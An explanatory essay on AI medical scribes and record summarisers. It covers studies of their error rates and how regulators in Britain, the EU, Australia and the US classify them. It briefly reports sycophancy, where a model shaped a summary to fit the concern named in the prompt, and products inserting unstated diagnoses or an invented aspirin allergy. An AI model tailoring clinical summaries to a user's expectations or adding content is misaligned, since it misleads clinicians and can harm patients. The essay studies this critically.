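Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight simulated consultations to seven commercial scribes. The products did best on a headache for which the clinician stated a clear diagnosis and plan, with a median of no errors. One of their worst results was on a rash that the clinician was unsure about and wanted to test further, with a median of five errors. One explanation is that a stated diagnosis shows the software what to keep, but eight consultations are too few to establish this, and Draper and colleagues offer other explanations, such as confusing speech. Each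 product also wrote summaries of much the same length whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven, so a patient who says more may have more left out because of the product's format.

If summarising were clerical work, informed people should largely agree on whether a summary was done properly, as they would about a typed letter. The audit by Fox and colleagues shows that they are far from agreeing. One AI model flagged thousands of possible errors in the 565 notes, and a strict panel of AI models then rejected any that it could defensibly reject. About 31% of the notes had at least one error that the panel upheld. The panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Unlike a wrong number, a missing fact is an error only if it belonged in the note. A further AI review of 40 rejected omissions attributed about two thirds of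 the rejections to a view that the fact was unimportant or not needed in that kind of note.

Fox and colleagues then took a fifth of the notes and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidate errors when told to reject whatever it defensibly could, and 79% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%, and Fox and colleagues call neither figure the true rate. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld nearly all the errors in the strict count, but also all 13 of the rejected ones they saw, so ordinary clinical opinion may be closer to the lenient result.

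The same problem affects studies with human reviewers. The physicians in Taylor's pilot at Davis counted an omission whenever the draft lacked something they would have included themselves, so the 18% omission rate depends on each doctor's own habits. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors in Draper and colleagues' study but 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' study. The reviewers' standards may not explain the whole gap, because the products differed too.

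A note also contains thinking that nobody spoke aloud. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), two Australian general practitioners (GPs) saw four simulated patients and wrote their own notes while four AI scribes listened. Three other GPs rated the notes without knowing that a person had written any of them. They marked the human notes down for "hallucinations" because the writers had recorded a high body mass index when the conversation covered only weight, and had named a liver function test when they had told the patient only that they would do some blood tests. These details came from the writers' own reasoning and plans, which no recording could have supplied.

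When a scribe goes beyond the conversation, it has no such reasoning to report. Four of the seven products tested by Draper and colleagues each once added a diagnosis the clinician had never mentioned, typically a benign enlarged prostate. That may well have been a good guess, but a clerk would not guess what was wrong with the patient. One product in the audit by Fox and colleagues repeatedly left out diagnoses the clinician had stated. In one case the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the advice without the diagnosis.

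The raters in the Australian experiment agreed fairly well about accuracy and thoroughness, which is some evidence that not every quality of a summary is a matter of taste. But they hardly agreed at all about how well a note synthesised the patient's condition, and each tended to prefer notes in their own style.

### Writing as part of thinking

Some doctors think that writing the note is part of working out what is wrong. Ursin and Salloch, in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, cite McCoy and colleagues for the view that note-taking is an inherent part of clinical reasoning, especially in complex cases. Mr Doyle's doctor might type "goes off when he stops" a line below "reflux", notice that the two don't fit well, and call him back. If she is given a finished summary that says reflux, she has much less chance to notice the mismatch.

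Ursin and Salloch describe AI scribes as "epistemic agents", meaning participants in producing knowledge, because they select and rearrange information, though the software has no intentions and the physician stays responsible. They acknowledge the main counterargument, that typing isn't reasoning and that a doctor freed from the keyboard may listen better and think harder. But they worry that doctors who passively receive notes may stop synthesising what they heard and identifying what they still don't know.

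Nobody has yet shown how large this effect is. A review described in SelectScience's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences, study finds* (2026) warns that scribes may deskill clinicians and deprive them of chances to learn clinical reasoning. Leung calls the effects of AI notes on clinical reasoning unknown. She cites a study on "cognitive debt", a loss of memory and engagement among people who wrote with AI, but it did not involve medicine. The argument is also weaker for simple notes, because a doctor loses little thinking when software writes up a routine vaccination.

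### The viewpoint by Goodman, Yi and Morgan

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made the best-known argument about AI summaries in a January 2024 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*. Goodman, the lead author, has degrees in law and epidemiology. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes the argument in detail.

The viewpoint starts from the premise that many different summaries of the same documents can be accurate. Goodman asked ChatGPT-4 to summarise a small set of anonymised clinical documents. When she ran the same prompt on the same discharge documents, the summaries differed in which of the patient's conditions they listed and which parts of the history they emphasised. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), the viewpoint argues that a summary's length, organisation and tone could all "nudge" a clinician's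 interpretation, even if nobody intended it.

Small changes to the prompt also changed the summaries in ways that could affect care. Goodman asked for a summary of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, mentioning concern about a heart attack in one prompt and about pneumonia in another, and got different results. She and her colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to fit their answers to what the user seems to expect. If Mr Doyle's next doctor asked for "a summary of his reflux history", she might get something close to the reflux summary and take it as independent support for what she already believed. A human assistant can make the same mistake, though a good one would mention the father's heart attack anyway.

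In their other example, a chest X-ray report noted chills and a dry cough, and the AI summary added "fever". Doctors recognise many diseases by a familiar cluster of features, and fever completes the cluster for pneumonia, so the added word could lead a doctor to a diagnosis she would not otherwise have made. Adding "burning" before "chest tightness" in Mr Doyle's note might have a similar effect. He never described the tightness that way, but a model could easily add the word for a man with years of heartburn.

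Fox and colleagues found a real product doing something comparable. During a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the product's note listed an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, so that entry could have led a later doctor to withhold it.

Goodman's tests were small and used a model that is now several generations old. The tests show that these effects can happen, but not how often current products cause them. The point that the same notes can have several accurate summaries depends much less on the model, since even a perfect model would have to produce one of them rather than another.

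The three authors also argue in the viewpoint that FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support gave makers an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding device regulation. FDA finished that guidance two months before ChatGPT's release. A summariser gives no specific diagnosis or risk score, reads text instead of images, addresses a professional, and lets her open the underlying documents. A maker could therefore read the guidance as instructions to keep the output in general prose and leave out the numbers. The authors expected that many summarisers could meet the exemption criteria if carefully implemented. The University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman works, repeated the "roadmap" claim in its announcement and warned of misdiagnosis and severe harm to patients.

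The claim is plausible, but the review criterion needs more attention, since doctors use summaries of long records because they don't have time to read the records themselves. However, FDA's January 2026 policy on single predictions has loosened the rules.

The authors ask for standards that test summaries for sycophancy and for small but important errors, and for clinical trials before hospitals adopt the tools widely. They also ask the FDA to state that some prompts, such as a request to summarise a patient's history "relevant to the risk of heart failure", turn a summariser into a medical device. They concede that the FDA lacks clear authority over most summarisers unless the law changes.

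The proposal about prompts is ingenious but hard to apply. Classification under device law depends mainly on the maker's purpose, but the doctor writes the prompt, and under the proposal the same software would be a device for one question and not for the next. The proposal also makes the plain request "summarise this record" look neutral, although that request needs a standard of relevance too. If the doctor doesn't provide one, the vendor's instructions or patterns in the model's training data will supply it, and she can't see it there.

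### The case for calling it clerical

Medical secretaries have condensed dictated letters for generations, and many American doctors employ scribes who sit in on consultations and draft the notes. Ursin and Salloch describe the human scribe as a "recorder under supervision". If a person without a medical degree can do this as office work, it is hard to see why the same work should become professional when software does it. The software's notes may also be similar in quality. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were comparable for adults but worse for children, and physicians had to write more of the notes themselves when they used the AI.

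This argument is good for conversations, where a human scribe works beside a doctor who heard everything and can correct the note the same day, but it is weaker for whole records. Hospitals usually ask a physician, not a scribe, to read six days of notes by several doctors and decide what the patient's family doctor needs to know. On the general medical wards of the University of California, San Francisco, people other than physicians rarely write discharge summaries. Long practice therefore suggests that a clerk can condense a conversation under supervision, but that condensing a record is a doctor's job.

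The argument also depends heavily on supervision. A doctor can delegate tasks that involve some judgment, as she does to a medical student, without making them clerical. Using a scribe is acceptable because she heard the conversation herself and knows the scribe's habits.

Another defence compares summaries with reference material. A textbook, a drug list and a table of test results all help a doctor reach a diagnosis without being one, and a summary might simply be a better index to the record. This works when a fixed rule determines the contents. "List all current medicines" requires no judgment from the software, except to resolve conflicts between entries. "List every symptom, what brings it on and what relieves it" would have kept the stairs, lunch and rest in Mr Doyle's note and left the interpretation to the reader. Makers could bring many summaries closer to clerical work by designing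 them this way, although the clinicians who wrote the rules would have exercised the judgment in advance. Rules that list everything also produce long notes, and fitting ten years of records on one page requires deciding what matters.

Defenders of the clerical view can also reply that influencing a doctor isn't enough to make a task medical. A receptionist who writes "stomach trouble" beside Mr Doyle's name on the appointment list may influence his doctor, and nobody thinks she is practising medicine. They are right that influence can't be the whole test. But the receptionist could do her job well by copying down the reason Mr Doyle gave for coming, whereas summarising his consultation well for the colleague takes more than repeating his own explanation.

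Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, tested a tool that summarises whole patient records. He liked the time it saved, but told MDedge's *AI in Medicine* in 2024 that it was "interpreting" the patient's history in ways that might be inaccurate. Newer tools probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a tool that made none would still be interpreting the history.

### What studies of AI summaries have measured

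The most careful comparison of whole-record summaries, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), used 100 randomly chosen hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the clinical notes, and 22 physicians compared it with the version by the patient's own doctors, without knowing which was which. They rated overall quality about equally, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI and 3.77 for the doctors, and had no clear preference. They found the AI narratives more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

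The AI narratives contained 2.91 errors on average, against 1.82 in the doctors'. Most of the difference came from omissions, which were about twice as common in the AI narratives (1.75 against 0.86). Invented details were no more common in the AI narratives than in the doctors'. Reviewers scored eleven errors as having the potential for permanent harm or worse. Six were in AI narratives and five in the doctors', and ten of the eleven were omissions. The likely harm from a whole narrative was low for both, but higher for the AI (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 7).

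Readers liked the two kinds of summary equally even though one left out about twice as much, so overall quality ratings are a poor way to check whether a summary contains what the next doctor needs. The study covered the easier cases, since it excluded transfers between specialties and very long sets of notes. Longer stays produce more notes to select from, which probably creates more chances for error. The study used a 2024 model, and newer models may omit less.

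Stanford researchers tried an AI summariser on a working ward because, as one of them, François Grolleau, put it, the amount of information in the system is "just too much for any human to process" (Stanford University, 2026). Their study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 8 May 2026. Every night from August to October 2025, software built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the admission note and daily progress notes to draft a hospital-course summary, an account of what had happened to the patient during the stay, and emailed it to the physicians. The ward discharged 384 patients in that time, and physicians used some of the AI text for 219 of them (57%).

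Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two, and judged that 88 would have had no potential for harm even without editing. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. Time per summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, but that difference could be due to chance.

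Stanford's announcement calls the summaries safe. The results are encouraging, but physicians commented on 40% of the summaries they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so little is known about the drafts they rejected. There was also no comparison group, and the fall in burnout may partly reflect the doctors' enthusiasm for a new tool. The physicians who judged the summaries had looked after the patients. The study did not follow the family doctors who receive the summaries, who did not see the hospital stay and whose decisions depend on what the summaries say.

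Studies differ on whether AI scribes write better notes than clinicians. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* study of 11 products, using five standardised primary care cases, found that clinicians wrote better notes. The Hospitalist reports that the gap was widest for a case of acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. Background noise and a clinician's face mask made the AI notes worse. In *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, AI notes beat doctors' handwritten notes in 48 of 49 encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa and tied in the other. Moderate to severe errors were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes. The two results are compatible. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) explains that the clinicians in the *Annals* study wrote from recordings,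 with no patient in front of them, while the Groote Schuur doctors were making notes during ordinary work.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* found that notes made with an AI scribe were generally longer than the GP's own but recorded fewer symptoms, even after the GPs had added to them. Doctors often didn't say their examination findings aloud, so the scribe could not include them. As at Davis, omissions in the tests by Draper and colleagues were less often serious than inventions (5.3% against 18.8%), but they were so much more common that they accounted for 60% of all the serious errors.

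These studies count errors, which is only part of what matters for Mr Doyle, since none of his three summaries contains a false statement. The Severance Hospital project came closer to measuring influence on decisions. Before the hospital adopted the tool, two physicians each rated 100 AI drafts of preanaesthetic assessments. They judged the effect on decision-making to be negative in 33 of the 200 ratings (16.5%), positive in 69 (34.5%) and absent in 98 (49%). The 16.5% is a share of ratings, so it doesn't mean that one patient in six received worse care. The physicians were also estimating the effect on decisions they didn't have to make, and the hospital had chosen a small model for speed and cost.

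According to Kim and colleagues, South Korea's regulator treats documentation software as a medical device only if it involves medical judgment. They deliberately left out of the drafts the parts of the assessment that require such judgment, including the anaesthetist's opinion and the standard grade of how fit a patient is for surgery. The drafts contained only background, such as past illnesses, medicines, test results and earlier consultations. The physicians still expected that background to change their decisions, for better or worse, in just over half of the ratings.

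## How four regulators classify the same AI summary

Suppose Mr Doyle's doctor uses an AI scribe to draft the reflux summary, which describes his chest tightness as something he attributes to reflux. She finds nothing false in the summary and signs it. The maker sells the scribe as a documentation tool and makes no medical claims for it.

In Sweden that scribe is probably a medical device, and its maker needs a certificate from an outside body. In England it is not a device, although the health service would have treated it as one a year earlier. In Australia it isn't a device either, but it might become one if it summarised Mr Doyle's whole record. In the United States its status depends on which of several provisions applies, and the FDA has not said which one does.

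In all four countries, the definition of a medical device depends on whether the maker intends the product for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, so the definitions explain little of the difference in classification. The regulators differ in what they accept as evidence of that purpose.

### Britain before July 2026

In April 2025 NHS England published guidance for hospitals and practices buying AI scribes. It treated summarising as a feature that could make a scribe a medical device. *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, an account by the law firm Burges Salmon, mentions a category of "high functionality medical device" for tools that use generative AI for further processing, such as summarisation. These tools needed MHRA registration and the appropriate certificate.

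NHS England then sent the health service a priority notification. According to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*, NHS England complained that some suppliers were approaching NHS organisations without meeting basic governance standards. It also required every scribe that generates summaries to have at least Class I status. By that interpretation, Mr Doyle's reflux summary came from a medical device. The regulatory burden was fairly light because makers certify Class I devices themselves.

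In *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, Bristows, another law firm, traces the uncertainty partly to ambiguous guidance on digital mental health products that the MHRA published in February 2025. Bristows calls NHS England's account of device law "contentious" and thinks it in effect made every scribe a device.

### What the MHRA decided

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA took the opposite view of summaries. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to hospitals from NHS England and the MHRA published that day, confirmed that products need not be regulated as devices if they are intended solely to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft correspondence or suggest clinical codes for a clinician's review. NHS England also revised its own guidance, which now refers buyers to the MHRA on the question.

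Both bodies were interpreting the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and they reached different conclusions about a common product within fifteen months, though Parliament had not changed the law in between. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the July guidance as a clarification because the MHRA was applying an existing test. For a maker that had registered its scribe as Class I to sell to the NHS, the guidance was still a reversal in practice.

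Three of the MHRA's examples matter most for Mr Doyle. In Example 1 a scribe produces a transcript, and in Example 2 it produces a summary. The MHRA classifies neither as a medical device and gives almost the same explanation for both. The product does an administrative task, a clinician checks the result, and the maker does not intend it to offer suggestions or information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter".

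The MHRA does not explain why choosing what to keep from a conversation is as administrative as typing all of it. Its closest argument is a comparison with software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. It reasons that such a summary may be valuable for clinical decisions, but documenting the meeting has no inherently medical purpose. This reasonably describes what the maker wants the software for, but it leaves out experts who missed the meeting and, like Mr Doyle's next doctor, have only the summary.

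The reflux, heart and lung summaries all fit Example 2, because each contains only what Mr Doyle and his doctor said. The MHRA's condition restricts additions, so it doesn't distinguish between these summaries, which differ in what they leave out.

Example 7 is the Example 2 scribe sold with the claim that it "guides diagnosis" and improves outcomes, which is enough to make it a device. The MHRA does not state the scribe's class, but its general rules suggest it could be Class IIa. Most software devices in Britain are Class I by default, but they move up to Class IIa if they "allow direct diagnosis". The MHRA counts a claim that software can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks as meeting that description, and "guides diagnosis" is very close to such a claim. The marketing claim alone might therefore take the scribe from no device regulation to assessment by an outside body, even though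 it still writes the same reflux summary.

One argument for this result is that doctors rely more on tools whose makers promise more. Another is that a regulator can ask a maker that advertises better patient outcomes to prove that claim. A maker that offers only a draft note promises much less, and a buyer can judge the draft by reading it. This second argument justifies checking the claim, but it doesn't show that the summary is safe without it.

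In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop with specialists from industry, the health service, universities and regulators, described in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. Participants discussed products including TORTUS, a scribe that transcribes consultations, extracts "clinically relevant information" and arranges it into notes and letters. Its maker had declared it a Class I device. The main regulatory difficulty was deciding where documentation becomes decision support.

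The delegates thought a product's actual functions and risks, not just its maker's stated intent, should ultimately decide whether it is a device. They also recognised that some summarising errors, such as a mistake about an allergy, are more dangerous than others. The workshop did not set MHRA policy, and in July the MHRA kept intended purpose as the test, with the product's functions as part of the evidence. Under the July examples, everything in that description of TORTUS could be administrative, including deciding which information is clinically relevant.

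The MHRA also expects makers to build limits into a language model so that a documentation tool doesn't start giving advice. Bristows points out that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device, so it is unclear what happens to a maker that ignores this expectation. Bristows suggests that the MHRA might treat a failure to restrict the software as an implied medical claim, which would make the software a device. Or the maker might breach DCB0129, the clinical safety standard for suppliers of NHS software, and lose its NHS customers.

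### The reaction in Britain

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, objected that AI scribes do more than transcribe. It called them "inference machines" because they identify, interpret and prioritise information, and so automatically judge what is relevant. The college argued that when the scribes' summaries inform diagnosis, treatment or coding, it is difficult to deny that they provide decision support "in all but name". It also objected that similar products could face different rules because of how they are marketed, as happens in Examples 2 and 7.

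The college is right about how the software works, since somebody or something has to decide whether the stairs or the lunch comes first in Mr Doyle's summary. But its conclusion doesn't follow from that alone, because the MHRA can accept that a summary involves inference and still hold that the maker intends only a record. The two disagree about whether the law should look at what a maker intends or at what the software does.

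The college also argued that if a scribe omits something and a patient comes to harm, more of the blame will now fall on individual clinicians and hospitals, and less will be shared within a regulated system. The July letter to hospitals largely supports this, since it leaves users responsible for validating anything a scribe generates before they rely on it for care. Boards must assure themselves about staff training, incident reporting, automation bias and the review of changes to a product. They should also have contracts that let them audit compliance and monitor performance, including when the vendor updates the AI model. These measures are sensible, but each hospital must now do separately much of the work that a device maker would have to do for all its customers.

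Anne Kinderlerer, who leads the college's work on digital health, warned that too little regulation now could lead to a larger correction later if failures make doctors and patients lose confidence in the technology. The college still wants AI scribes that can help order the right tests and produce structured data, and it fears that the MHRA's decision will leave hospitals with separate tools that don't work together.

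The trade association techUK defended the MHRA in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). It argued that most scribes on the market are administrative tools that help with record keeping and make no clinical decisions, and that device status had only ever been a cautious, interim position. It also argued that rules should be proportionate to risk, and that a framework is not proportionate if it imposes the same requirements on a scribe as on an algorithm that reads medical images.

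Identical requirements were not necessary, however, because device law already has risk classes. NHS England had asked only for the lowest class, which involves no outside assessment. techUK's argument is stronger against Class IIa, which the Swedish regulator requires.

techUK also noted that hospitals remain free to insist on device classification when they buy. This is less of a safeguard than it sounds. If the MHRA considers a plain summariser not to be a device, its maker can't easily produce a device certificate for it without adding the kind of medical claim that appears in Example 7.

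BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also worry about "lossy compression" of the recording before it is summarised, in which software discards sound it treats as inessential to save space. If this causes errors, it affects word-for-word transcripts as well, and even Example 1 would involve a choice about what to keep. The size of the effect is uncertain, since telephone calls also discard a great deal of sound and remain intelligible.

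On 6 August, eight days after the guidance, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into the use of these tools in hospitals. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, use of scribes is accelerating while their effects on safety are not fully understood, and research has focused more on efficiency than on risk. The investigators will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what the risks are, and who considers themselves accountable. They expect to report in summer 2027. HSSIB attributes the investigation to concerns that stakeholders had raised and does not present it as a response to the MHRA.

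HSSIB also doubts that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents are mature enough to reveal new risks. Patient Safety Learning cites Health Service Journal figures that support this. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a problem with a device, received five reports about AI scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May. They concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. Experts had expected more, and said that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it.

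These figures slightly weaken both sides' arguments. The health service treated summarising scribes as devices for at least part of that year, so device status alone did not produce much reporting. But five reports are not evidence that the tools are safe, and makers no longer have a legal duty to report serious incidents involving scribes that the MHRA places outside device law.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

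Under European law, a regulator first decides whether software is a medical device, which European guidance calls qualification, and then decides its risk class. The main guidance on both steps is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11 rev. 1. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance does not bind courts.

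The first step in the guidance is to determine whether the software does more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. A scribe that writes up Mr Doyle's consultation clearly passes the first two tests. The third is as open to argument as it is in Britain, and a maker could still say that it intends the scribe only to produce a record.

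The second step depends on Rule 11 of the European device regulation, which has three parts:

- Software that provides information used to take decisions for diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
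- All other software is in Class I.

The coordination group reads the first part broadly. In a passage that the Swedish company Tandem Health quotes, the group says that all medical device software characteristically provides information for such decisions, so the first part is "generally applicable". That leaves very little for Class I, which OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* calls "a small residual category". The June 2025 revision clarified the first part with new examples but did not change the rule's structure.

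A British regulator who decides that a scribe is a device can still leave it in Class I, but a European regulator who makes the same decision will probably have to put it in Class IIa, which requires an outside assessor, called a notified body. Whether a scribe counts as a device therefore matters more in Europe, and makers there are more tempted to understate what their products do so that they don't qualify.

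### The Swedish inspection

In early 2026 the Swedish Medical Products Agency began inspecting AI scribes used in Swedish health care. Tandem Health, one of the companies inspected, published its account of the preliminary report in *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026), with the agency's permission. The company acknowledges a commercial interest in the subject. It expected the final report later in 2026.

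The inspectors read Tandem's marketing, instructions and technical documents, watched a demonstration, and tested the scribe with simulated consultations. Tandem had already certified the scribe as a Class I device. The agency concluded that Class I was incompatible with the European regulation and that the scribe belonged "at minimum" in Class IIa. It recorded this as a minor nonconformity because Tandem was already preparing for the higher class. Tandem obtained its Class IIa certificate on 21 May 2026, and the agency accepted that the fault had been fixed.

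Its central reason was that the scribe's notes are a basis for later decisions about the patient's care, even if nobody uses them to make a decision during the consultation. The agency did not think it mattered whether the doctor had made up her mind before the note was finished. Mr Doyle's doctor had already decided to renew his tablets when the scribe drafted the reflux summary, but in two weeks a colleague will read "which he puts down to reflux" and decide whether to order heart tests.

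Two further findings supported this. The software inferred and structured clinical information rather than only transcribing it. Tandem's own risk file, where a device maker lists what could go wrong, also included a delayed diagnosis caused by misinterpreted information, a scenario close to Mr Doyle's case. The agency reasoned that software whose errors could delay a diagnosis must be capable of influencing clinical decisions.

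Later use is a good guide to risk, but by itself it covers too many products. A typed referral letter also informs later care, but nobody regards the word processor as a Class IIa device. The qualification step excludes the word processor because it has no medical purpose of its own. The agency did not have to argue that Tandem's scribe qualified, because Tandem had already declared it a device. A maker that denied any medical purpose from the start would be a harder case, and Tandem's account does not show in detail how the agency would handle it.

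Using the risk file as evidence can put careful makers at a disadvantage. A maker that carefully documents how its scribe might harm patients gives regulators a reason to put the scribe in a higher class, while a maker that never declares its scribe a device doesn't have to write a risk file under device law. Regulators can limit this problem by testing products themselves, as the Swedish inspectors did.

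Tandem argues that the reasoning applies to all AI scribes in the European Union that work in the same way. The Swedish agency applied EU-wide law, so other regulators have good reason to pay attention, but they don't have to agree. In the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Manual on borderline and classification for medical devices* (2026), a collection of agreed answers to difficult cases, the member states' experts repeat that national authorities and courts decide the status of individual products. They also warn that conflicting interpretations can endanger public health and distort the market. Bristows wrote in July 2026 that the EU had no definitive guidance on scribes, despite long-standing rumours that the experts were considering an example after a referral from Norway.

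The class may also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulation that would move some software into lower classes. If the final text included scribes in that change, a maker could again certify a tool like Tandem's without an outside assessor. The Swedish agency, Läkemedelsverket, warned in its response that notified bodies might leave the market, because the changes would affect their ability to keep their expertise and remain profitable. Class IIa offers patients little protection if too few competent assessors remain to examine the products.

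For now, European device law applies in Northern Ireland, so an AI scribe that the MHRA considers administrative in Liverpool could need a notified body's certificate in Belfast if regulators there followed the Swedish reasoning.

### The Australian test of added content

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records, transcribes and translates a conversation into a written record, and adds no "new clinical content or suggestions" that the health professional did not explicitly state. A scribe that suggests its own diagnosis, treatment or investigation probably is a device.

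The TGA uses nearly the same examples as the MHRA, often in the same words. Software that only transcribes or summarises a conversation is not a device, but a summariser advertised as guiding diagnosis is. Marketing can therefore change a product's status in Australia too. The added-content test matters most for products whose makers claim no medical purpose, because the TGA also considers the software's design and features.

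Mr Doyle's doctor never mentioned angina. If the scribe wrote "possible angina" in the note, it would be adding a diagnosis. If it suggested an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, it would be adding an investigation. Either addition would make the scribe a medical device if its maker had designed it to make such additions. The reflux summary adds neither, so it is administrative.

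This is easier to check than intention, because an inspector can compare the note with the recording. But "explicitly stated by the health professional" can't be meant literally, since most of any note consists of what the patient said. Writing "exertional chest tightness" for a tight feeling on the stairs is a borderline case, because nobody used the word "exertional" and it brings the note closer to a diagnosis. The TGA does not say whether translating a patient's words into medical language can add clinical content.

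The TGA is stricter than the MHRA about summaries of whole records. Both give an example of a scribe that drafts a discharge summary or letter and may draw on the patient's electronic record, and both place it outside device law. But the TGA adds the condition that the product "does not determine what is relevant" from that record. It says the scribe must not assign clinical significance to the information, including by selecting what matters from the patient's history.

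Read literally, this condition would exclude most useful tools. A program that condenses ten years of Mr Doyle's notes into one page has to decide whether to include his father's heart attack. It could avoid such decisions only by following a fixed rule, such as listing every current medicine, or by including everything.

Another part of the TGA's guidance supports the opposite conclusion. In a table of functions, the TGA describes the administrative version of a record summary as one that organises information "without assessing its clinical significance". The device version selects, prioritises, analyses or interprets information "to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions". A record summariser normally selects and prioritises information without making suggestions, so it matches neither description. A maker could cite the table to argue that its program isn't a device because it suggests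 nothing, and the TGA could cite the discharge example to reply that it is one because the program chose what was relevant.

In Australia, decision support software that counts as a medical device can be exempt from inclusion in the national register of devices, which is otherwise a condition of sale. A scribe qualifies only if its sole purpose is to provide recommendations to a health professional, without replacing clinical judgment. It must show how it reached each recommendation, and it may not analyse information that came from another medical device. The maker must notify the TGA and still meet the basic principles of safety and performance. A scribe that wrote "possible angina" from the conversation alone might qualify, but probably not if it also used Mr Doyle's ECG, because the recording comes from another device.

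The TGA does not mention in its advice on scribes that this exemption changed on 1 November 2026, so a maker that relied on the advice alone could be following old conditions.

### The American routes

The FDA appears to have issued no ruling or guidance specifically on AI scribes, so an American maker has to work out which general rules cover its summary, and several could apply.

The maker's simplest argument is the British one, that a documentation tool has no medical purpose and so is not a device. If FDA disagreed, the maker could rely on the exclusion for patient records. A clinician reviews and signs the reflux summary, so the main difficulty would be the exclusion's ban on interpreting records. The software does interpret what Mr Doyle said, but the ban covers only interpretation for a medical purpose, and the maker would say the software interprets his words to document them. This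 reading is reasonable, though FDA has not endorsed it for AI summaries.

The other route is the decision-support exemption, which Goodman and her colleagues expected many summarisers to satisfy. The reflux summary appears to meet the first two criteria. The software processes speech as language and does not take a measurement from the patient's body, though a program that analysed the sound of Mr Doyle's morning cough for signs of lung disease probably would. His symptoms are also the kind of medical information clinicians normally discuss.

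The reflux summary fits the third criterion less well, because the software must be intended to support or provide recommendations, and the summary contains none. The maker also can't easily use both the records exclusion and the decision-support exemption for one function, because it would have to describe the same text as only a record for the first and as an aid to decisions about care for the second.

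Whether the summary meets the fourth criterion, independent review, depends on who reads it. Mr Doyle's doctor heard the conversation and can check the summary against her memory. His next doctor, who did not hear it, could review the summary independently only if the maker gave her the transcript or recording and she had time to use it. A general explanation of how the language model works would not include the fact that he stops on the landing and the tightness passes.

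FDA came closest to addressing the question in January 2026, in one of the seven examples that accompany its policy on single recommendations. In that example, software summarises a radiologist's findings from a scan in a draft for her report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist reviews, revises and finalises the draft. Under the policy, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software.

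That is more lenient than in Britain or Australia, where adding a diagnosis that the clinician had not given would make the software a device that the regulator expects to supervise. It also suggests that FDA would be unlikely to pursue a summary of the same findings without a diagnosis. But the example depends on favourable facts. The radiologist looked at the scan, wrote the findings and still has both in front of her, so she is unusually well placed to notice errors in the draft.

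Mr Doyle's own doctor is in a similar position to the radiologist when she signs his note. If the scribe drafted "consistent with angina" from her account of the visit, the maker could cite the radiology example and expect FDA to leave the tool alone. FDA might answer that new chest tightness is urgent, and so outside the policy, or that several diagnoses were still plausible. The example does not protect a tool that summarises other doctors' notes for a reader who never met the patient.

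### Comparing the four reasons

In the table, the European row follows the Swedish finding, and the American row is an inference from FDA's general rules.

| Regime | Main reason | Reflux summary | Same summary, sold as guiding diagnosis | Summary designed to add "possible angina" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stated purpose | Not a device | Device, perhaps Class IIa | Device |
| European Union | Later use of the output | Device, at least Class IIa | Device, at least Class IIa | Device, at least Class IIa |
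| Australia | Added content | Not a device | Device | Device, possibly exempt from registration |
| United States | Reviewability | Probably not regulated | Unclear, may qualify as exempt decision support | Probably a device, but FDA may not enforce the rules |

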